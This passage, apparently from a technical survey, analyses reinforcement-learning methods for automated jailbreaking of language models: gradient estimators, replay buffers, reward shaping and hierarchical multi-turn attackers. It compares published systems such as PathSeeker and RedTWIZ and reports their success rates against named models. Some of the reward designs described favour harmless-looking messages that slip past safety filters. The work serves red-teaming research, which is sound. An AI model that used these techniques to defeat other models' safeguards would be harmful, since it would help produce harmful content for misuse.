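The usual repair in MADDPG is the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed for networks that contain random choices. It starts from an exact way to sample from a list. If item $i$ has probability $\pi_i$, draw a number $u_i$ evenly between 0 and 1 for each item, turn it into noise, and take the item with the highest total:

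$$\arg\max_i\,(\log \pi_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i).$$

This noise has a Gumbel distribution, for which item $i$ wins with probability exactly $\pi_i$. All the randomness is now in the noise, so the only step without a useful derivative is picking the maximum. The Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a smooth one:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

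The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how close the soft vector is to a single choice. Suppose the probabilities of "shorten", "rephrase" and "expand" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives −0.59, −0.20 and −1.91, so "rephrase" has the highest total and is chosen.

| Temperature | Shorten | Rephrase | Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
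| 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

A helper model still can't carry out an edit that is 54% "rephrase". The *straight-through* version, which Jang and colleagues suggest for reinforcement learning with discrete actions, therefore uses two vectors. The environment and the critic receive the hard choice $(0, 1, 0)$, but the program calculates the gradient as if the soft vector had been used. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) uses this version in MADDPG and describes the resulting gradient as biased.

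Both versions give the actor a usable derivative, but they still depend on the critic's slope. In the example with two edits, if the actor's score for "rephrase" is the log-odds of $p$, the correct gradient at $p = 0.9$ is $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.018$. Averaging over the noise with the faulty critic gives the following gradients.

| Temperature | Soft vector | Straight-through |
|---|---|---|
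| 1 | −0.021 | −0.046 |
| 0.1 | +0.011 | +0.008 |

The soft and straight-through average gradients both push the actor the wrong way at a temperature of 1, and the right way but too weakly at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the soft vector jumps almost directly from one end to the other, so its average gradient depends only on the difference between the critic's values at the two ends, as it should. The straight-through average also approaches the correct value of 0.018 here, but only because the critic's curve is a parabola.

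A low temperature makes gradients noisier, because most draws produce almost no gradient and a few produce a very large one. Jang and colleagues describe this trade-off, and they usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. In one of their tests, a network with ten-way random choices predicted the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. The straight-through version reached a loss of 59.7, compared with 73.1 for the estimator behind ordinary policy gradients. But the loss in that test was a known, differentiable function, whereas in red-teaming the gradient comes from a critic that only estimates the judge's scores.

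### How much the choice of estimator matters

Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, tested whether a better estimator improves MADDPG. An earlier benchmark had found that MADDPG did badly in grid worlds, where agents choose among discrete moves, and its authors suspected that the bias of the Gumbel-softmax was the cause. Tilbury and colleagues compared the standard straight-through version at temperature 1 with four alternatives on nine cooperative tasks, using five random seeds for each.

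Two of the alternatives change only the temperature; one sets it below 1, and the other lowers it gradually. A third, Gumbel-Rao, averages the gradient over several draws of noise that all lead to the same choice. The *gapped straight-through* estimator samples an action, then replaces the noise with a fixed adjustment that puts the chosen action's score ahead of the others by a set gap. The table gives the highest average return during training on four of the tasks.

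| Task | Standard | Lower temperature | Gradually lowered | Gumbel-Rao | Gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, two agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, four agents, five food items | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Warehouse, two robots | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Warehouse, four robots | 2.68 | 3.18 | 2.23 | 3.17 | 4.16 |

The gapped estimator's 55% gain with four warehouse robots was the largest in the study, but the margins of error were wide (0.49 for the standard version and 0.97 for the gapped one). The estimator made no significant difference to the highest return on the easiest tasks or with two robots. It also helped three agents on two of the larger foraging grids, so the number of agents wasn't the only thing that mattered.

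Tilbury and colleagues conclude that the bias of the standard estimator hurts MADDPG. The gain from a lower temperature supports this, but the other results are harder to interpret because the gapped estimator was designed to reduce noise, and Gumbel-Rao reduces noise without changing the bias at a given temperature. The researchers tuned the alternatives on one task in each environment but left the standard version at a temperature of 1, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

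Lowering the temperature gradually did worse than the standard version on most tasks. Tilbury and colleagues suggest that this is because they chose poor starting and final temperatures, or because the temperature also controls how much the agents explore. The exploration argument doesn't fit the straight-through version well. Dividing every score by the same temperature doesn't change which score is highest, so the temperature has no direct effect on which action the agent tries. The high starting temperature may instead have made the early gradients more biased.

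The gapped estimator takes about 2.6 times as long to compute (357 microseconds instead of 136 for a choice among five actions), but the extra time is trivial next to a call to a language model. Papers can easily leave out which estimator they used. Tilbury and colleagues had to read the code behind two earlier papers to find the temperature of 1, which neither paper stated. If a red-teaming paper reports only that it trained its agents with MADDPG, it omits the choice of estimator, which can change the results considerably.

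### Rounding to the nearest action

Another repair lets the actor output any point in a continuous space and then replaces it with a nearby real action. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015) developed this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* for lists too long to check item by item. Each action has a vector that describes it. The program finds the $k$ listed actions closest to the actor's point, called a proto-action. The critic estimates the value of each, and the agent carries out the one with the highest estimate.

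Training follows DDPG. The critic learns from the action the agent carried out, while the actor follows the critic's slope at the proto-action. The critic again has no data at that point, but when thousands of similar actions surround it, their values constrain the slope much better than the values at two distant ends do.

The method learned to balance a pole on a cart by choosing from a million possible forces, considering only the nearest action each time. Recommending items from a catalogue was harder, because items with similar vectors could have very different values. With 13,138 items, the agent failed to learn when it always took the nearest one. Comparing the nearest 5% or 10% worked about as well as comparing them all. Training ran about 15 times faster when the agent compared 1% of the items than when it compared the whole catalogue.

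Unlike forces, edits have no natural order. Suppose a designer numbers three edits 1, 2 and 3, with values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. An actor that outputs 1.2 selects edit 1, the nearest whole number. A smooth curve through the three values slopes downward from edit 1 towards edit 2, so the actor moves back towards edit 1 and never reaches edit 3, the best one. Renumbering the same edits could change the result.

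Dulac-Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that taking the nearest action may be enough for small lists, citing earlier work with at most 21 actions. But those actions came from a single continuous dimension. For three unordered edits, it makes more sense to set $k = 3$ and compare them all, although the actor's output then has no effect on the choice.

Rounding is more promising for large collections of text. The jailbreak tactics in Zymet and colleagues' collection, for example, already have vectors that reflect their meaning. Some newer methods don't need a stored list. *Dynamic Neighborhood Construction for Structured Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2023) searches around the proto-action and handles up to $10^{73}$ actions if they have a regular structure. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) also searches with the critic, because simple rounding often misses the best action. It then trains the actor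 to move closer to a high-value action from a set of samples instead of following the critic's slope.

### Summing over the whole list

With a short list, the actor can output a probability for each edit, and the program can calculate the expected value exactly:

$$J(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(s) = \sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Although the edits are discrete, their probabilities vary continuously, so the gradient passes through the probabilities rather than the action. In the two-edit example, $J = 0.4(1-p) + 0.6p$, which has a slope of 0.2 for every $p$. The faulty critic produces the same slope because the sum uses only its values at the two endpoints, which are correct.

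Summing over five edits takes five critic evaluations, or one if the critic has an output for each edit. The critic is a small network, and evaluating it sends no extra prompts to the helper model, the target or the judge. The sum is much larger with 50,000 possible tokens, and summing over every possible message is impossible.

An ordinary *categorical policy gradient*, such as the one in PPO, also works with probabilities but learns only from the edit that the agent tried. At $p = 0.9$, the example's expected reward is 0.58. If the agent tries "rephrase", the advantage is 0.02 and the gradient with respect to the log-odds is $0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.002$. If it tries "shorten", the advantage is −0.18 and the gradient is $-0.18 \times -0.9 = 0.162$. The average is again

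$$0.9 \times 0.002 + 0.1 \times 0.162 = 0.018,$$

but nine times out of ten the agent gets almost no signal. The exact sum gives 0.018 every time. *Mean Actor-Critic* (2017) proves that averaging over all actions reduces the variance of the gradient under modest assumptions, and *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) develops the same idea for continuous actions, where the sum becomes an integral.

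For two agents with five edits each, there are two ways to sum a centralised critic's values. Each agent can hold its partner's edit fixed and sum over its own five, much as COMA does to calculate its baseline. Or the program can sum over all 25 pairs, weighted by both agents' probabilities. This second method also removes the noise from the partner's choice, which Lyu and colleagues identified as a drawback of centralised critics, but it becomes impractical for large teams because the number of combinations grows quickly.

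The sum is exact for the critic's values, but those values may be wrong. If the critic overrates "shorten" at 0.65, the slope becomes $0.6 - 0.65 = -0.05$, and the actor moves the wrong way every time. A policy gradient that uses the judge's actual scores, with the critic only as a baseline, would still be right on average. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) found that summing over actions can improve performance in practice, but this requires a reasonably accurate critic, and Chen and colleagues doubted RLbreaker would have one.

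### Discrete soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is another off-policy method from continuous control. It rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, as measured by the *entropy* of its policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Christodoulou (2019), in *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings*, adapted it to lists by replacing random samples with an exact sum. The value of a state becomes

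$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy. The actor maximises the same sum, so it needs no Gumbel noise. In a single step, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. With values of 0.4 and 0.6 and $\alpha = 0.1$, it chooses "rephrase" 88% of the time and keeps trying "shorten" the other 12%. This keeps the choice of edits varied, but the attacks can still be alike if the helper model writes similar prompts each time.

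Christodoulou tested the method on 20 Atari games with only 100,000 steps per game. Without any tuning, it beat Rainbow, a strong and carefully tuned off-policy method, on ten of them.

Later studies found discrete soft actor-critic less reliable. In *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported that it underestimates values and can be unstable. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) traced most of the trouble to the entropy term in the critic's training target. They removed entropy from that target but kept it for the actor, then averaged the middle half of the results on 20 games. On a scale where 1 is human performance, this version scored 0.92, compared with 0.78 for a deep Q-network and 0.68 for PPO. The original version could also do well, but only when $\alpha$ was tuned for each game.

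When Asad and colleagues removed entropy from the actor too, the score fell to about zero. With only the critic's values to maximise, the actor settled on a few actions before the critic had learned which were good. An exact gradient therefore doesn't remove the need for exploration, and an attacker that sums over its edits would need an entropy bonus or another mechanism to keep it trying all of them.

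### Matching the method to the list

Most prompt-editing attackers choose from 5 to 25 edits, and with so few there is little reason to follow the critic's slope. PPO is the simplest choice when calls to the target are cheap or the critic is unreliable. Discrete SAC without entropy in the critic, or another method that sums over the edits, makes more sense when calls are expensive and the replay buffer is large enough to train a good critic. The Atari results favour the off-policy methods, but Mohammedalamen and colleagues found no clear advantage for a double deep Q-network over PPO when they attacked language models.

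Gumbel-softmax is useful when one agent's choice feeds directly into another network during training. Lowe and colleagues used it for discrete messages between agents. It can also keep an existing MADDPG system running with few changes, in which case Tilbury and colleagues' results favour the gapped estimator, or at least a temperature below 1. Researchers still use MADDPG with short lists. For example, in *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained predators that could move in four directions or stay still to chase prey. Using a centralised critic doesn't require MADDPG, because the critic can value each of the five moves as easily as it can supply a slope.

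## Which other assumptions of continuous control hold for prompt editing?

Summing over a short list removes the need for a slope, but methods from continuous control also assume that similar actions have similar effects, that the agent observes enough to predict what follows, that old experience stays valid, that rewards arrive often and vary smoothly, and that each step takes little compute. Simulated robots largely meet these conditions. Prompt editing meets few of them fully, and some of the remedies conflict with each other.

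### Similar actions, similar effects

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG. TD3 relies on the similarity of nearby actions in two places. Like DDPG, it explores by adding a little random noise to each action. It also adds noise when it calculates the value that the critic learns to predict:

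$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'\big(s',\ \mu'(s') + \epsilon\big).$$

Here $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are delayed copies of the critic and actor, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5. Without this noise, the actor could settle on a narrow, erroneous peak in the critic's values. The noise spreads each estimate over nearby actions, which flattens such peaks. Fujimoto and colleagues call this target policy smoothing.

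Neither kind of noise is useful for a list of edits. Suppose the actor picks one of five edits and outputs a one-hot vector. The smoothing noise can change each entry by at most 0.5, so it can produce a tie but never a different choice. The exploration noise is half as large and would change the choice less than once in a billion steps. Larger noise would change it more often, but only to a random edit, because no edit on the list is closer to the chosen one than any other.

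Methods that choose from a list of edits therefore explore by picking some at random. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained a double deep Q-network that began with only random choices and reduced their share to 5% over 5,000 steps. Their PPO agent sampled edits from its own probabilities and received a small bonus for keeping them spread out. At a 5% rate, random choice tries each of five edits on 1% of steps. That is practical for five edits, but with 50,000 tokens it would try each one far too rarely.

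Smoothness returns if the action is a continuous vector that steers a language model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, froze a language model and trained a small planner to output such a vector in each round of a conversation. The system turns the vector into extra embeddings at the front of the model's input, which changes what the model writes. Individual messages are still discrete, but their probabilities vary continuously with the vector $a$, and so does the expected reward:

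$$J(a) = \sum_y p(y \mid a)\,R(y).$$

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) used this design to attack coding assistants. They first trained the planner to reproduce the unsteered attacker's behaviour, then collected 10,000 conversations with Gaussian noise added to the vectors. The planner learned from these conversations using TD3+BC, a version of TD3 for fixed datasets. The table shows success rates on the original goals and on goals the planner had not seen in training.

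| Target | Original goals, unsteered | Original goals, steered | New goals, unsteered | New goals, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.25% | 74.25% | 76.25% | 77.25% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.50% | 64.25% | 51.00% | 57.25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.75% | 43.00% | 30.50% | 33.50% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 75.25% | 77.50% | 66.25% | 70.25% |

A smooth action space makes TD3 usable here, but the gain is small. Steering helped in all eight comparisons, by at most 6.25 percentage points. Every rate is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests about 400 conversations per test. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce any one of these gaps, although it is less likely to produce eight in the same direction.

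### Does overestimation matter with five actions?

The "twin" in TD3's name refers to a remedy for overly optimistic critics. Q-learning sets the value of the next state to the highest estimate among the available actions, and the critic has often overrated the action with that estimate. Suppose five edits are each worth 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the five estimates will average about 0.62. The critic then learns from this inflated value, so the error passes back to earlier steps. In a five-step episode without discounting, it could add up to almost 0.5 at the first step.

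Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under some basic assumptions, training an actor along the critic's gradient causes the same overestimation bias. They also measured the bias in DDPG on two simulated robots, where the critic's estimates clearly exceeded the actual returns. The actor shifts toward actions the critic overrates, and the critic then bases further estimates on those actions.

Their remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate:

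$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i'\big(s',\ \mu'(s') + \epsilon\big).$$

If the first critic picks the edit in the example and the second critic's errors are independent, the lower of the two estimates averages 0.49. This is slightly too low, but an underestimate does less harm than an overestimate because the actor avoids underrated actions and the error doesn't spread. In practice, both critics learn from the same buffer and the same target $y$, so their errors are partly correlated and taking the minimum removes less of the bias.

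Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 on four simulated robots, removing one part of the algorithm at a time. The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps each. The "delayed" part of TD3 updates the actor once for every two updates of the critics.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the twin minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
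| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |

The twin minimum was by far the most important part on Ant but made no clear difference on HalfCheetah. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) extends it to centralised critics. With these critics, a method that searches all joint actions picks the highest of a larger number of noisy estimates, which increases overestimation. With two agents and 25 pairs of edits, the highest estimate in the example would average about 0.70.

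A short list of edits therefore reduces overestimation but doesn't remove it, and the choice of algorithm matters more. PPO's critic predicts the returns of the current policy and never takes a maximum over actions. RLbreaker has no critic. The double deep Q-network counters overestimation by using one network to pick the next edit and a delayed copy to estimate its value. It matched PPO against language models, so overestimation didn't visibly hold it back, but Mohammedalamen and colleagues didn't test a version without this separation.

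An agent that keeps exploring five edits will soon try the ones it overrates and correct its estimates. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings can't do this, so TD3+BC also penalises the actor for straying from the recorded actions. Twin critics are most useful when learning from fixed recordings. Elsewhere they may overcorrect, since Zhou and colleagues found that discrete soft actor-critic tends to underestimate values.

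### Does the agent see enough?

A critic that learns from the value of the next state relies on the current state containing everything needed to predict what follows. A simulated robot's joint angles and speeds nearly meet this condition. The full text of a conversation does too, if the target stays the same and receives the whole text, because its next reply then depends only on that text. An embedding of one prompt or reply omits much of the information in the conversation. Mohammedalamen and colleagues clear the target's context only at the end of an episode, so earlier exchanges can affect a reply even though the agent's observation encodes just one text.

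Adding history to an observation can test whether the observation was already sufficient. If it was, the best achievable success rate would stay the same. Yoon and colleagues varied the number of past steps in TrailBlazer's memory, with Llama 3.2 11B as the target and RLbreaker as the version without memory.

| Remembered steps | Attack success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2% | 21.4 |
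| 1 | 65.4% | 17.9 |
| 2 | 85.3% | 17.3 |
| 3 | 83.3% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 89.7% | 17.9 |
| 5 | 95.5% | 6.3 |

A memory of one step already includes features of the latest reply, so the further rise of 30 points suggests that older exchanges matter too. Training episodes lasted at most five steps, so a memory of five covers the whole episode. The query counts vary too erratically for the smaller differences to be meaningful. Yoon and colleagues used a memory of four steps for their other targets and chose five for this one to boost performance, so the top figure may be slightly inflated.

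### When old experience goes out of date

Learning from a replay buffer relies on stored steps having the same outcome if they were repeated today. This holds for a robot whose physics stay the same throughout training, but it can fail for a language model, because a developer can patch it. Suppose an edit earned a reward of 0.9 in 1,000 stored steps and earns nothing after a patch. After 100 new attempts, a critic that learns equally from all 1,100 steps will still estimate the edit's value at about 0.82. Sending the old prompts to the patched target would correct the rewards, but it would also use the calls that replay was meant to save.

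Yoon and colleagues' transfer tests show that an attacker trained on one target can fail almost completely on another. TrailBlazer succeeded on 85.3% of requests against GPT-oss 20B when trained on that model, but on only 1.3% when trained on Llama 3.2 11B. In the other direction, training on GPT-oss gave 93.6% against Llama, close to the 95.5% from training on Llama itself. These tests replaced the whole model, which is a bigger change than a patch, and transferred a policy instead of a buffer, but they show that it is hard to predict how much a change of target will hurt an attacker.

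*Active Attacks* deals with this by discarding old data. Its attacker learns from a replay buffer using a method based on generative flow networks, which aim to sample many good prompts instead of only the best one. At regular intervals, the researchers train the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far. They then empty the buffer and reset the attacker to its original weights, but save the successful prompts separately for the target's final safety training.

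One experiment compared this with the same method against a fixed target. Prompts from the patched-target version succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model that had trained on the fixed-target version's prompts. In the reverse test, the success rate was 0.07%. Attacker training took 22 hours 34 minutes, and patching the target added only 1 hour 18 minutes, though the target was small, at 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison changes the target, the attacker's weights and the buffer together, so it doesn't show how much emptying the buffer contributed.

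If the critic is centralised, a changing partner is less of a problem than a changing target, because each stored step includes both agents' edits and their shared reward.

Many systems avoid the problem by collecting new data for every update. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which trains attacker and defender together, generates each batch with the current policy. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) collects several attacks per goal in each round, updates the attacker once, then uses the updated attacker for the next round.

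Some uses of stored prompts remain valid when the target changes. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) tests an attacker that combines PPO with a buffer of stored prompts, which it uses to reward variety. Whether two prompts resemble each other doesn't depend on the target, so patching the target doesn't invalidate this reward.

### An off-policy attacker

At an AAAI 2026 workshop, Ikramullah, Lee and colleagues presented *A Collaborative Multi-Agent Framework for Jailbreaking with RL-Based Dynamic Prompting*, which describes an attacker built around replay. Despite the title, only one agent learns. It uses soft actor-critic to choose one of five kinds of edit and to set three continuous parameters: the prompt's length, the randomness of the wording and the strength of any persona. A helper model then edits the prompt accordingly. The reward is a weighted sum of the judge's ratings for success, stealth,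 novelty, efficiency and impact, minus penalties for cost and repetition. Episodes last up to three turns.

The buffer holds up to 500,000 steps, sorted by reward into five groups, and each training batch draws equally from all five. If 2% of the stored steps fall into the highest group, ordinary sampling would put about five of them in a batch of 256, while this method puts in about 51. The algorithm gives these rare successes less weight to compensate for drawing them more often.

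With up to ten calls per request, the attacker's success rate was 95.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, 94.3% on Mistral 7B and 72.4% on Llama 3. On GPT-oss 20B it was 9.1%. Ikramullah and colleagues credit replay with much of the efficiency, because their attacker used 2.41 calls per success on Mistral while RLbreaker used 7.0, but the RLbreaker figure comes from an earlier paper with a different set of requests. On Llama 3, the two attackers had identical success rates, and the new one needed 10.5 calls per success. The researchers left comparisons with PPO and tests without replay to future work, so these results don't show whether replay helped.

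Stored rewards can also go out of date. The reward weights favour stealth and novelty early in training, and success and impact later. The design also rescales each rating using the lowest and highest values in the buffer, so a rating of 6 becomes 0.67 when the range is 2 to 8, but 0.60 once the range has widened to 0 to 10. The same attempt against the same target can therefore earn different rewards at different times. Storing the raw ratings and recalculating the reward at each update would fix this, but the paper doesn't specify whether the buffer holds raw ratings or calculated rewards. Ikramullah and colleagues train on one target at a time to keep the feedback stable, but they don't state whether they empty the buffer before switching targets.

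### When most replies are refusals

A simulated runner earns a reward for its speed at every step, and a slightly better stride earns slightly more. By contrast, a language model may refuse ten versions of a request and then answer the eleventh. *Learning to Attack and Defend* scores every turn of a conversation separately. This makes rewards frequent, but a refused prompt earns almost nothing, even if it prepares a later success.

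The judge's confidence can make refusals more informative. Horal and colleagues take the difference $d$ between the judge's raw scores for "yes, this is a failure" and "no", and use

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/10}}.$$

Dividing $d$ by 10 gives two refusals with $d = -10$ and $d = -5$ rewards of 0.27 and 0.38, instead of 0.00005 and 0.007, which are almost the same. The larger gap gives the attacker a stronger training signal to favor the second refusal, but this helps only if the judge's confidence reflects how close the target came to complying.

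### Two levels for long conversations

*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) addresses long conversations and sparse rewards with hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task between policies that act at different time scales. The high-level policy receives the conversation and the attack goal, then generates a short guide for the next message. The low-level policy receives the conversation and the guide, but not the goal, and generates the message token by token. Both policies train with PPO, and each has its own critic.

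The division shortens the chain of decisions between an action and its reward. Writing five 100-token messages takes 500 token choices but only five guide choices. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Belaire and colleagues used, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its value, while one five steps away keeps 95%.

The high-level policy's reward for one turn is

$$R(\text{reply}) - R(\text{message}),$$

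where $R$ is the probability that a guard model assigns to "unsafe". A message rated 0.3 that draws a reply rated 0.8 earns 0.5. The subtraction favours harmless-looking messages, which are also harder for a filter to catch. The critic adds the expected value of later turns, so a message can earn credit for preparing a success.

The low-level policy receives the same reward plus a bonus for following the guide. To divide this total among tokens, the algorithm finds the five tokens that receive the most attention in the guard model, then removes each one alone and in every pair, giving 15 shortened messages. A token's reward is the average drop in the total when it is missing. The algorithm reuses the target's original reply for every shortened message, so it needs no further calls to the target. But the drop therefore measures a change in the guard model's rating, and the target might have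 answered the shortened message differently.

Belaire and colleagues trained their attacker against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with seven other methods. The table shows the attack success rate within five turns on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Target | What the target sees | Hierarchical attacker | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Latest message | 75.2% | 65.0% |
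| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole conversation | 62.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Latest message | 35.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Whole conversation | 41.0% | 20.0% |

The advantage is largest when the target remembers the conversation, as chatbots normally do. Some of the other methods were at a disadvantage there because they were single-message attacks that Belaire and colleagues had to adapt to conversations.

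Tests of the separate parts give better evidence for the hierarchy. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 75.2% with both levels trained, 47.0% with only the low level trained and 40.7% with only the high level trained. A low-level policy alone reached 31.2%, and an untrained attacker 2.1%. In a 30-turn test where the target saw the whole conversation, the full system reached 95.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and 55.0% on GPT-4o, against 35.0% and 12.5% for the low level alone. The paper's appendix gives 97.0% instead of 95.0%, and a few other results also differ between its tables, so small gaps deserve little weight.

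The two levels cooperate but have slightly different rewards. As the low-level policy learns, it produces different messages from the same guide, so the high-level policy's environment keeps changing. PPO suits this arrangement because it discards old data.

### What a step costs

Fujimoto and colleagues could run a million steps per task because a physics simulator is fast. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues placed safeguards around a target, each attempt at a request took up to four model calls: the helper's rewrite, a check of the prompt, the target's reply and a check of that reply. They limited those experiments to 10,000 steps because of the calls required. Belaire and colleagues also trained on about 10,000 steps, which took ten hours on two high-end GPUs. A million steps at that rate would take about six weeks.

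Training in Yoon and colleagues' experiments took between five and seven hours, and the time didn't rise steadily with the length of the memory. Calls to language models probably took up most of that time, so a larger policy network or a second critic should add little to it.

Replay saves steps only while the old data remain valid. PPO saves steps more safely by making repeated passes over each new batch. Belaire and colleagues made five passes, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues made four. Smaller helper models also speed up training, and stopping hopeless episodes early saves model calls.

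Another option is to learn fewer decisions. Horal and colleagues treated the choice among seven complete attack strategies as a bandit problem. After 200 trial conversations spread evenly over them, three adaptive rules reached success rates of 84% to 85% in the next 200, compared with 78% for continuing to rotate through the strategies. The difference of 12 to 14 successes could be chance, but a learner this simple can at least start adapting after a few hundred conversations.

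| Assumption | Status in prompt editing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar actions have similar effects | Fails for a list of edits; holds on average for steering vectors | Sample edits at random; use noise only with vectors |
| The observation is enough | Fails for one embedding; holds for the full conversation with a fixed target | Add a memory of earlier steps |
| Old experience stays valid | Holds only while the target and the reward formula stay the same | Empty the buffer after a change, or collect new data |
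| Rewards are frequent and smooth | Holds in part, with a graded judge | Use the judge's confidence; split long tasks into levels |
| Steps are cheap | Fails | Reuse new batches; use smaller helpers; learn fewer decisions |

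## Do two cooperating agents attack better than one?

*PathSeeker* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) directly tests cooperation by training two policies at the same time to edit one prompt. It reports that the pair far outperformed a single agent against one of two targets, and credits the multi-agent design. The system later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering under the name *MazeBreaker*. All the targets tested in 2024 are now old, but the comparison is still worth examining because few others exist.

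### Two agents and one prompt

A PathSeeker prompt consists of a harmful question and a template that surrounds it. The question agent can soften the question, add irrelevant words, split it into smaller questions, restructure its grammar or substitute synonyms. The template agent chooses from the same five edits as RLbreaker, such as shortening or rephrasing. Both agents use GPT-4o-mini as their helper model. Bugnot and colleagues found that edits interfere with each other, which should happen less here because each agent changes only its own part of the prompt. Neither agent can choose to leave its part unchanged.

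Each round starts with a question drawn at random from a set of 100 and a template from a pool that initially holds 77 handwritten ones. In 95% of rounds, the system picks the template that scores highest under a rule based on past success, and in the rest it picks one at random. Each agent then chooses an edit, the target replies, and a template that succeeds joins the pool.

An embedding model with 23 million parameters produces two vectors, one representing the prompt and the target's reply, and the other representing the question and the template. Both agents receive both vectors and the reward, so unlike RLbreaker's agent, they have information about the target's reply.

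Lin, Ma and colleagues train the agents with MADDPG, which they argue lets each agent account for the other's choice when making its own. In standard MADDPG, however, only the critics receive the partner's action as input. Since the two actors share all their inputs, a single network with two outputs could represent the same factored policy. They don't explain in the method section how MADDPG handles two lists of five edits, or whether they use Gumbel-softmax, whose settings can change the results considerably.

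### A reward for fuller answers

RLbreaker rewards replies that resemble a reference answer from another model. Lin, Ma and colleagues object that this steers the target towards copying that model, and that it works poorly when the two models misbehave in different ways. Their own reward combines a harm score $J$, which the judge sets between 0 and 200, with an information score $IQ$, and needs no reference answer. To calculate $IQ$, GPT-4o-mini extracts the parts of the reply relevant to the question, and the program counts their nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Refusals tend to be short, so a rising count may mean the target has begun to answer.

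The reward depends on how much each score has changed since the previous value:

$$r = \alpha f(\Delta IQ) + (1-\alpha) f(\Delta J), \qquad f(\Delta) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+|\Delta|) & \text{if } \Delta \ge 0 \\ -\ln(1+|\Delta|) & \text{if } \Delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

The two parts have equal weight, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Suppose the information score rises by 28 and the judge's score falls by 10. Then

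$$r = 0.5\ln 29 - 0.5\ln 11 \approx 1.68 - 1.20 = 0.48.$$

The agents earn a positive reward for a reply that contains more relevant words than the last one, even though the judge rates it as less harmful.

The logarithm keeps large changes from dominating, but it also keeps gains and losses from cancelling. If the information score rises by 7 four times in a row, the agents earn $0.5 \times 4\ln 8 \approx 4.16$. If it then drops by 28 in one step, they lose only $0.5\ln 29 \approx 1.68$. The score is back where it started, but the agents have a net reward of 2.48. The simple difference that Zhang and colleagues used for prompt editing would give a total of zero.

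The reward may also compare scores from different questions. As Lin, Ma and colleagues describe the process, every round draws a new question and template, so the previous score would normally belong to a different question. Moving from a hard question to an easy one would then raise the reward regardless of what the agents did. Keeping a separate previous score for each question would fix this, but they don't mention doing so.

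### The 3,000-round comparison

To test whether two agents help, Lin, Ma and colleagues ran three versions of the system for 3,000 rounds each. The first picked both edits at random. The second used a single deep Q-network (DQN) to choose among all 25 pairs of edits. The third used two MADDPG agents, each choosing from five edits.

Success was measured after the search had finished. *Top-1 success* is the share of 100 questions on which the most effective template works. *Top-5 success* is the share on which at least one of the five most effective templates works, so it allows up to five tries per question.

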